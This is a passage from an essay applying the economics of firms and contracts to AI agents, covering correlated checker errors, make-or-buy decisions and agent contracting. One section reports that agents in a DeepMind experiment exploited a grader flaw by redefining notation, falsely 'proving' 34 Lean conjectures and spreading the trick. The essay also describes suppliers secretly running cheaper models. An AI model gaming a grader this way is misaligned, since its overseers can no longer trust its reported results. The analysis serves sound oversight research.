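Researchers disagree about how much it helps to use a checker from another company. Hossain and colleagues found almost the same correlation between strong models from different providers (0.42) as among the Gemini models (0.40). *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found substantially higher correlation between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture, and also between more accurate models. *Hidden Clones* (2026), which tested 17 models on questions about images, measured 0.67 within families and 0.53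 across them. Together, the 17 models were worth fewer than three independent voters. Using a checker from a different family seems to help somewhat, but most of the overlap remains.

The overlap can extend to the specific wrong answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 percent, while the best single model scored 90.5. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested a different kind of model, built to make judgements, and LLM judges also made nearly all of its confident errors.

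Lu and colleagues measured what this means for a checker's usefulness. Suppose a model keeps producing answers until the checker accepts one. If the model is right with probability $p$, and the checker accepts a share $a$ of right answers and a share $b$ of wrong ones, the checker eventually raises accuracy by

$$\frac{pa}{pa + (1-p)b} - p$$

With $p = 0.6$ and $a = 0.9$, a checker that accepts 30 percent of wrong answers raises accuracy by 22 percentage points. One that accepts 70 percent raises it by 6 points, and one that accepts 90 percent does not raise it at all.

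Models in the study gained least from checking their own answers and most from having a model from another family check them. The more similar two models' solutions were, the more wrong answers the checker accepted. Reasoning training made the Qwen models much better at solving problems and at checking other families' work, but it also made them accept more of their own wrong answers. Self-checking may add little partly because strong models already check their work as they solve a problem, which leaves few errors for a second check by the same model to find. Qwen3 checked itself in 96 percent of its answers and the DeepSeek models in 73 percent. These are open models from 2025 or earlier, and the sizes of the gains may not carry over to current ones.

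*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) explains that if a worker and a checker make the same internally consistent error, comparing their answers won't reveal it. The study looks for signs of shared error in the models' internal activity instead. For some work, an owner can more simply run the code or have a program verify the proof. Such a program doesn't share the models' weaknesses, though it may miss other errors.

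### One hundred agents and a faulty grader

Google DeepMind learned this in an experiment on how large groups of agents collaborate. In *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them*, Constantin (2026) reports that 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro had to prove 71 mathematical conjectures in Lean, a language that lets a program check each step of a proof. Each agent had a mathematical persona and its own computing environment. The agents could write to each other privately or on a public board, and every proof the grading program accepted went into a library they could all read. Their instructions forbade cheating and threatened "zero credit" for it, but only the grader enforced the ban.

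The agents solved 37 problems legitimately in the first 57 minutes. Then an agent called prover-theta got stuck and found that the grader mishandled answers with nested brackets. It then found a larger flaw. The grader blocked four Lean commands that agents could use to cheat, but it let them define their own notation. An agent could therefore leave the text of a conjecture untouched, change what its symbols meant, and prove something trivial. The trick spread through the library and later through messages. Within 27 minutes the agents had falsely "solved" the other 34 problems, at nearly twice their earlier rate.

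Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, gives DeepMind's breakdown of how the agents behaved.

| Group | Share of agents | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9% | Used the trick |
| Converts | 5% | Hesitated, then used it |
| Whistleblowers | 24% | Refused to use it and raised the alarm |
| Unaware | 62% | Never learned of the trick before the problems ran out |

Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory best fits the agents who switched to cheating. The grader measured whether a proof passed, while the owner wanted the proof to be genuine. A problem disappeared from the list once it had an accepted proof, so an honest agent could work on it for a long time and get nothing. Clark recounts that some agents gave up honest work after cheats repeatedly beat them to a result. Others saw false proofs enter the library and concluded that the threat of zero credit would not be carried out.

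The theory doesn't explain the whistleblowers. Of the 38 agents that knew about the trick, 24 refused to use it, although they had the same model and the same incentives as the 14 that did. An instruction that nobody enforced was enough for most of them. This was a single run, and the shares might differ in another.

The other three mechanisms fit less well. The grader was a program and couldn't return a favor, so Tirole's collusion between supervisor and worker played no part. Correlated errors weren't the cause either, since the flaw was in the grader and two dozen copies of the same model identified the cheating. The effort of checking may have mattered a little. A stricter grader, or a second check of any proof that redefined its symbols, would have taken more work to set up, but very little compared with the value of knowing which proofs were real.

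The whistleblowers also had a problem that none of the four mechanisms covers. They found and reported the fault but could do nothing about it. Prover-beta demanded that the cheats be disqualified and stopped proving theorems in protest. Prover-rho told everyone on the public board that the solutions were fake, and several agents proposed repairs to the grader. There was a private channel for complaints, but the people at DeepMind, who were the only ones with a stake in the result, weren't actively watching it. As in the simulated consultancies of Shen and colleagues, the agents that objected had no right to stop the work.

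DeepMind could have tested the grader in Rahman's way, by submitting proofs it knew to be false. It could also have let the agents halt the grading, but false alarms make this risky in a large group. If each of 100 agents independently raises a false alarm 1 percent of the time, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one of them stops the work. Requiring three agents to agree lowers this to about 8 percent, and the 24 whistleblowers would easily have met that requirement. If the agents are copies of one model, the chance is probably higher than 8 percent, because they are likely to raise the same false alarms.

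## Make or buy: using agents that belong to someone else

The agents and the grader in that experiment both belonged to Google DeepMind, so its staff could read the messages and repair the grader once they noticed the problem. A company that rents an agent from a supplier usually can't do either, so if the work is poor, it can only complain or stop renting the agent.

The make-or-buy decision is a company's choice between doing work itself and buying it from another company. Coase's rule is to buy when that costs less, and Williamson tried to predict when it would. He argued that companies tend to bring work in-house when three conditions hold at once: one party has made an investment that is worth little outside the relationship (asset specificity), the future is uncertain, and the partners are opportunistic, meaning that they will exploit each other's weaknesses if they benefit.

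Each condition matters only when the others also hold. A customer with no specific investment can go to another supplier. If the parties could foresee everything, they could settle it all in a contract in advance, and if they could trust each other to be fair, a vague promise would be enough.

It is doubtful whether sub-agents that work for one owner have interests of their own, but this doubt matters less for an outside agent. Even if the agent wants nothing for itself, the company that owns it wants to make money and chooses the agent's model, instructions and price.

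### A hold-up in the online shop

Suppose the online shop rents a customer-service agent. The shop spends $60,000 converting its order records to the format the agent reads, writing prompts and collecting test cases. This work makes the agent worth $100,000 more to the shop over the next two years, so the investment is worthwhile.

Six months later, the supplier releases a new version and wants to renegotiate the price, which the contract fixed only for the old one. The shop can't get its $60,000 back. Suppose nothing it built works with any other agent. Then the shop will lose the whole $100,000 if the talks fail, and the supplier knows this. If they split that amount equally, the shop keeps $50,000, which is less than it spent. A shop that foresees this won't invest, and the two companies miss a joint gain of $40,000. Economists call this the hold-up problem.

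The danger is smaller if the shop can switch. Let $V$ be the gain from the investment, $I$ its cost, and $s$ the share of the gain that the shop would keep if it moved to another supplier, after paying for the move. The two sides then bargain only over the rest, and the shop can expect

$$sV + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-s)V$$

This exceeds the cost of the investment if

$$s > \frac{2I}{V} - 1$$

In this example $s$ has to be above 0.2, so the shop should invest as long as switching would cost it less than $80,000.

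AI can make switching suppliers either easier or harder. *The Headless Firm* predicts that customers will be able to replace a supplier instantly, because a coding agent can rewrite prompts and convert data for the new one. But it also predicts that suppliers' agents will learn from each customer's emails, contracts and exceptions in ways that rivals can't copy. These predictions are hard to reconcile, because a shop that left its supplier after two years would lose what the supplier's agents had learned about it.

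Who provides the agent also matters. *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues) distinguishes "bring-your-own" agents from "bowling-shoe" agents, which a platform lends to its visitors as a bowling alley lends shoes. A shop that brings its own agent can take its data and preferences from one platform to the next, which limits hold-up. A platform's agent has better access to the platform's data and tools, but it is harder to leave and may steer the shop towards whatever earns the platform most. Platforms may also block customers' own agents, so the shop may not always have a choice.

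### Ownership and what the contract leaves open

Williamson's argument raises the question of why ownership should help, since people inside one company can exploit each other too. Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore answered it in two papers, published in 1986 and 1990, that founded the property-rights theory of the firm. In their theory, an asset's owner holds the residual control right, which is the right to decide whatever the contract leaves open. Ownership therefore determines what each side can do if talks fail. This affects how much each side gets if the talks succeed, and so how much it is willing to invest beforehand.

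The shop's supplier owns the agent and can replace the model behind it, even if that breaks the shop's prompts. If the shop owned the agent, for example by running an open model on its own computers, it could keep the old version and the full $100,000, so it would be willing to invest.

But the supplier may also have an investment to make. Suppose it could spend $30,000 on improvements worth $50,000. As long as it owns the agent, it can sell the improved version to other customers if the shop won't pay, so it can count on the full $50,000. If the shop owns the agent, the supplier has to bargain with the shop and can expect only $25,000, which doesn't cover the $30,000.

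| Who controls the agent | Shop invests | Supplier invests | Joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier | No | Yes | $20,000 |
| The shop | Yes | No | $40,000 |
| The shop has a permanent copy of the old version, and the supplier owns the improved one | Yes | Yes | $60,000 |

Between the first two arrangements, the agent should belong to whichever side's investment adds more, which here is the shop. Bringing work in-house therefore has a drawback even when hold-up is a real danger, because protecting one side's investment weakens the other side's reason to invest.

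The last row is possible because an AI model can be copied, so two companies can each run the same model, whereas only one company can control a factory. A permanent copy doesn't remove the problem entirely, because it loses value as newer models overtake it, and the supplier may worry that the shop will pass it on.

### The forecast that companies will buy more

Shahidi and colleagues point out that AI agents may soon do the work behind Coase's transaction costs very cheaply. An agent can request many quotes at once and negotiate for months without taking up an employee's time. They therefore expect large shifts in what companies make and what they buy. If the cost of organizing work inside companies stayed the same, more work would move to the market.

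This forecast assumes that agents know what their owners want and act on it reliably, and that the savings aren't lost elsewhere. Shahidi and colleagues describe how the savings could be lost. When applying for a job takes almost no effort, employers receive too many applications to read. The same could happen with requests for quotes. If 1,000 shops each ask five of 100 suppliers for a quote and then buy from one, a supplier receives on average 50 requests and makes ten sales. If every shop asks every supplier, each supplier receives 1,000 requests and still makes ten sales on average. Sellers may also make their prices harder to compare. Many economists expected the internet to eliminate price differences between sellers, but those differences largely persisted.

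*The Headless Firm* gives a more specific reason to expect more buying. If 20 suppliers' systems each need a connection to every other, someone has to maintain 190 connections, and a 21st supplier adds 20 more. If they all use a common standard, each needs only one connection, so a company could combine many small, specialised suppliers without excessive costs.

The company still has to check the work. The paper writes the cost of checking a task that involves $k$ suppliers as

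$$b\,k^{\gamma} + d\,q\,k^{2}$$

The first term is the cost of checking each supplier's part separately. It grows slowly if the company can reuse its tests, in which case $\gamma$ is below 1. The second term is the cost of making the parts agree, where $q$ is the chance that the company has to compare them pair by pair. The constants $b$ and $d$ set the scale.

Suppose $b$ and $d$ are both 1 and $\gamma$ is 0.5. If the parts never have to agree, checking costs 2 with four suppliers and 4 with sixteen. If there is a 10 percent chance that they must agree, checking costs 3.6 with four and 29.6 with sixteen. The shop could therefore buy translations of its product descriptions from several suppliers, but it would be unwise to buy its database and payment code from different suppliers, because both have to store prices the same way.

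The paper makes two predictions whose failure would refute its theory. Once a common standard is in place, adding a supplier should take about the same effort however many there already are. The total cost of coordination per task should also stay roughly stable as the number of suppliers grows. The evidence so far is anecdotal, such as reports that tools are quick to connect through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for linking AI models to tools and data. The paper's authors also founded a company that builds infrastructure for this market.

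Even *The Headless Firm* predicts that buying will increase only in some industries. It predicts small, specialised companies in fields such as law and medicine, where knowledge changes quickly and a specialist can spread the cost of keeping up over many customers. In logistics and manufacturing, where knowledge is more stable, it predicts that AI will make large companies larger.

### The forecast that companies will keep work inside

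Hydari and Muzaffar (2026), in *Redrawing the AI Map*, accept that AI makes it cheaper to combine services from different companies. But they argue that a company that buys work from another often remains responsible for it. For example, a lawyer who files a brief is responsible for it even if an outside agent found every citation correctly.

Hydari and Muzaffar's theory predicts that companies will buy work that is easy to check and for which a supplier can take responsibility, such as extracting data from standard documents. They will keep work in-house if it is hard to check or if nobody else can take responsibility for it, such as signing off an audit. Many jobs contain both kinds of work. A company might buy a score for each potential supplier's financial risk but decide itself which suppliers to approve. Hydari and Muzaffar cite reports that Walmart divides supplier negotiations in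 a similar way, with an automated system handling the dialogue while Walmart sets the limits and keeps the approval process.

Buying the wrong kind of work can cause problems later. Suppose the shop prompts a supplier's agent to refund any order under $50 without asking. If nobody tests this rule, records who wrote it, or updates it when the shop's policy changes, the shop is still responsible for refunds it no longer controls. Hydari and Muzaffar call the accumulated cost of sorting out such rules "rule debt". They expect some companies to bring work back in-house once this debt becomes visible.

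They also see a hold-up problem for suppliers. If customers reach the shop only through another company's orchestrator, that company sees what they ask for, which alternatives they consider and what satisfies them. It can use this knowledge to rank the shop lower or to offer a competing service. A common technical standard doesn't prevent this, because it lets the shop connect to the orchestrator but doesn't give the shop the customers' requests.

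The theory would be wrong if companies routinely let suppliers take final responsibility for hard-to-check work without insurance, certification or some other guarantee. Buying a lot of computing from outside wouldn't contradict it, because Hydari and Muzaffar count work as internal whenever the company controls the evidence and the final approval. This makes their theory harder to refute than it first appears. Their examples illustrate the theory but don't test it.

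The boundary between what companies do in-house and what they buy can also move. Automated investment services, for example, operated within the existing rules for registered advisers while regulators clarified their expectations. Better tests, insurance and professional guarantees could similarly let companies buy work they now do themselves.

Hadfield and Koh give a different reason to expect large firms. AI may reduce the cost of coordinating work within firms as well as between them, and it may let skills learned in one market carry over to others. They describe a model in which, as these changes continue, an economy of many specialised firms suddenly becomes one with a few large firms that operate in many industries.

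| Forecast | Main premise | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| More buying (Shahidi and colleagues) | Agents make searching and contracting much cheaper | Companies use agents for both but don't buy a larger share of their work |
| More buying in fast-changing fields (*The Headless Firm*) | Suppliers' parts rarely have to agree with each other | Coordination cost per task rises with the number of suppliers |
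| Responsible work stays inside (Hydari and Muzaffar) | Checking is costly and responsibility is hard to transfer | Suppliers take final responsibility for such work without guarantees |
| Companies grow broader (Hadfield and Koh) | AI lowers coordination costs inside companies | Companies narrow their range as those costs fall |

The first and third forecasts can both be right. For example, a law firm might buy all its drafting from outside agents while its own lawyers sign every document. The first and last conflict more directly, because they depend on whether AI lowers costs more between companies or inside them, and none of these papers measures that.

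### A supplier that secretly uses a cheaper model

Opportunism by an outside agent's owner can be hard to detect. A supplier that bills by the token can make answers longer than necessary, or run a cheaper model than the customer expects. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (Sreenivas and Larson, 2026) examines a contract in which the customer pays for results instead, and can measure the quality of the output but can't see which model the supplier ran or how many tokens it used.

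In their model, accuracy rises with the number of tokens $x$ but levels off:

$$q_m(x) = M_m\left(1 - e^{-k_m x}\right)$$

Here $M_m$ is the highest accuracy that model $m$ can reach, and $k_m$ measures how quickly it gets there. The supplier receives a share $\alpha$ of the output's value and pays $c_m$ per token, so its profit is

$$\alpha\,q_m(x) - c_m x$$

For each model, the supplier uses tokens until another one would cost more than it earns. The resulting accuracy is

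$$M_m\left(1 - \frac{\tau_m}{\alpha}\right), \qquad \tau_m = \frac{c_m}{M_m k_m}$$

Here $\tau_m$ is the smallest share at which the supplier would spend any tokens on the model. Some models also need a minimum number of tokens before they produce anything useful, and the study includes this minimum as a fixed cost.

A larger share usually makes the supplier work slightly harder, but at one point, the switching threshold, it also makes the supplier change models. Sreenivas and Larson fitted their formula to small open models, including the 1- and 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2. On mathematics problems, the smaller version can reach 50 percent accuracy and the larger one 82 percent. They set the larger version's price per token at four times the smaller one's. The table uses these fitted values and values each percentage point of accuracy at 1.

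| Supplier's share | Model it uses | Accuracy | Value the customer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | Smaller | 43% | 37 |
| 36% | Smaller | 47% | 30 |
| 37% | Larger | 71% | 44 |
| 50% | Larger | 74% | 37 |

A customer who pays 36 percent is worse off than one who pays 14 percent, because the supplier keeps most of the extra money as profit. At one percentage point more, the supplier switches to the better model, and accuracy rises by more than 20 points. This customer therefore does best by paying just enough to make the supplier switch.

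Sreenivas and Larson tested whether a supplier would find these thresholds by trial and error. A simple learning algorithm acted as the supplier, with six pairs of models on mathematics and eight on a multi-subject test of knowledge and reasoning. Its thresholds were usually within 10 to 15 percent of the predicted ones. For the two Llama models on mathematics, it switched at a share of 41 percent, against a predicted 37 percent. In two cases, the better model used so many tokens before becoming useful that the supplier would never choose it, even if the supplier could keep the entire value of the output. In two others, the better model was always more profitable, so the supplier had no reason to cheat.

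The researchers chose the prices, mostly so that a switch would occur, and didn't observe any real supplier. Their results therefore show what a profit-maximizing supplier would do, but not how often suppliers secretly use cheaper AI models. The contract also requires the customer to measure quality, and their main model assumes that measuring it costs nothing. The contract works best for the kind of work that Hydari and Muzaffar expect companies to buy anyway.

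### When agents negotiate their own contracts

Companies could also let their agents make agreements with each other. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) introduces a game called CT-Bench to study whether contracts help agents that pursue separate goals. Two agents cross a board of red and blue squares, and each step uses up a chip of the matching color. One agent has red chips and the other has blue, so they often need each other's help. Each earns 20 points for reaching the goal and 5 for every chip it has left.

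An agent can promise to pay for its partner's later steps in return for help now. The partner that helps first risks hold-up, because it may get nothing back. Without contracts, agents failed to keep 32 percent of these promises on average, either because they chose not to or because they had run out of chips. The rate ranged from 1 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94 percent for Qwen-3-30B, so opportunism, or something that looks like it, depends heavily on the model.

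Wyse and colleagues then let the agents negotiate a contract before the game. In one version, another LLM turned the agreement into code that transferred the chips automatically. In another, the agreement stayed in ordinary language, and an LLM judge decided at each step whether it applied. On boards where neither agent could reach the goal alone, both reached it 61 percent of the time without a contract, 79 percent with a contract in code, and 46 percent with a contract in ordinary language.

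The agents promised about the same number of steps under either kind of contract, and on average too few for both players to finish. They therefore had to make further deals during the game, but agents with a contract in ordinary language proposed less than half as many as those with a contract in code. When agents with a contract in ordinary language turned down a deal, they gave the existing contract as a reason 94 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent for contracts in code. Some agents apparently treated an incomplete contract as if it were complete.

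This result fits the property-rights theory, which is about what contracts leave open. Code can enforce only the promises that the agents remembered to make. On this small board, one negotiation could in principle have covered every step, but a supplier and a customer who work together for years can't foresee everything their contract would need to cover.

Contracts also didn't give both agents a reason to sign. On boards where only one agent needed help, a contract in code raised the weaker agent's score by 68 percent but made no significant difference to the stronger one's. A third kind of contract let the agents trade points, so the weaker one could offer points for help. In 39 percent of cases on these boards, points were to go in only one direction. The stronger agent did especially well with take-it-or-leave-it offers, gaining an average of 7.4 points.

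These results come from six models from 2025, each playing against a copy of itself, usually once per board. Newer agents may negotiate better contracts, and agents from different companies may behave differently.

### A town where prices hardly moved

Even with cheap and reliable contracts, a market can replace a manager only if the agents change their prices when demand changes, because markets coordinate work through prices.

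Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026), in *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, simulated a town based on the tourist district of Pokhara in Nepal. The town had 762 places with 3,981 items for sale. Its 100 agents worked and shopped, and some ran businesses. The researchers compared two-week runs in which a tourist arrived on average every two hours with runs in which six arrived every hour.

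| | Few tourists | Many tourists | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business revenue (rupees) | 289,370 | 1,337,007 | 4.62 times |
| Businesses with sales | 304 | 458 | 1.50 times |
| Revenue per active business (rupees) | 953 | 2,922 | 3.07 times |
| Wages paid (rupees) | 260,389 | 267,459 | 1.03 times |
| Items whose price changed | 0.27% | 0.32% | Not significant |

With twelve times as many tourists, revenue more than quadrupled, but wages and prices hardly changed. Business owners could set both, yet agents used the tool for changing prices only about 18 times per run, out of about 28,000 actions. In a separate experiment, 20 agents received 5,000 rupees each and still had 97 percent of it almost two weeks later. By two estimates, they spent 3 to 4 percent of the money, while human households typically spend 20 to 50 percent of a windfall.

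This is a warning that agents don't automatically behave like the traders in an economics textbook, but it is weak evidence against markets of agents in general. Regmi and colleagues acknowledge that the simulation's design partly caused the fixed prices, and they didn't try reminding owners that they could raise wages. A real company would probably give its pricing agent a goal and a record of sales.

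All the agents in a run also used the same model. In a human town, one innkeeper might try a higher price and others might copy her, but copies of a model may all tend to leave prices unchanged. Replacing the model changed every outcome the researchers compared. Removing the agents' memory had no detectable effect on the economy, but that test covered only six pairs of runs.

Agents that do adjust prices can cause the opposite problem by learning to keep prices high, which makes those prices a poor guide to what is scarce. Hadfield and Koh cite experiments in which separate pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level, and evidence that something similar happened at German petrol stations after they began using algorithmic pricing in 2017.

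None of this compares a market with a manager directly. An experimenter could do so by giving the same agents the same tasks and computing budget twice, first letting them bid for the tasks and then having an orchestrator assign them. The theory predicts that bidding will do best when the tasks are separate and each agent knows how much computing it would need, and that the orchestrator will do best when one agent's work has to fit another's.
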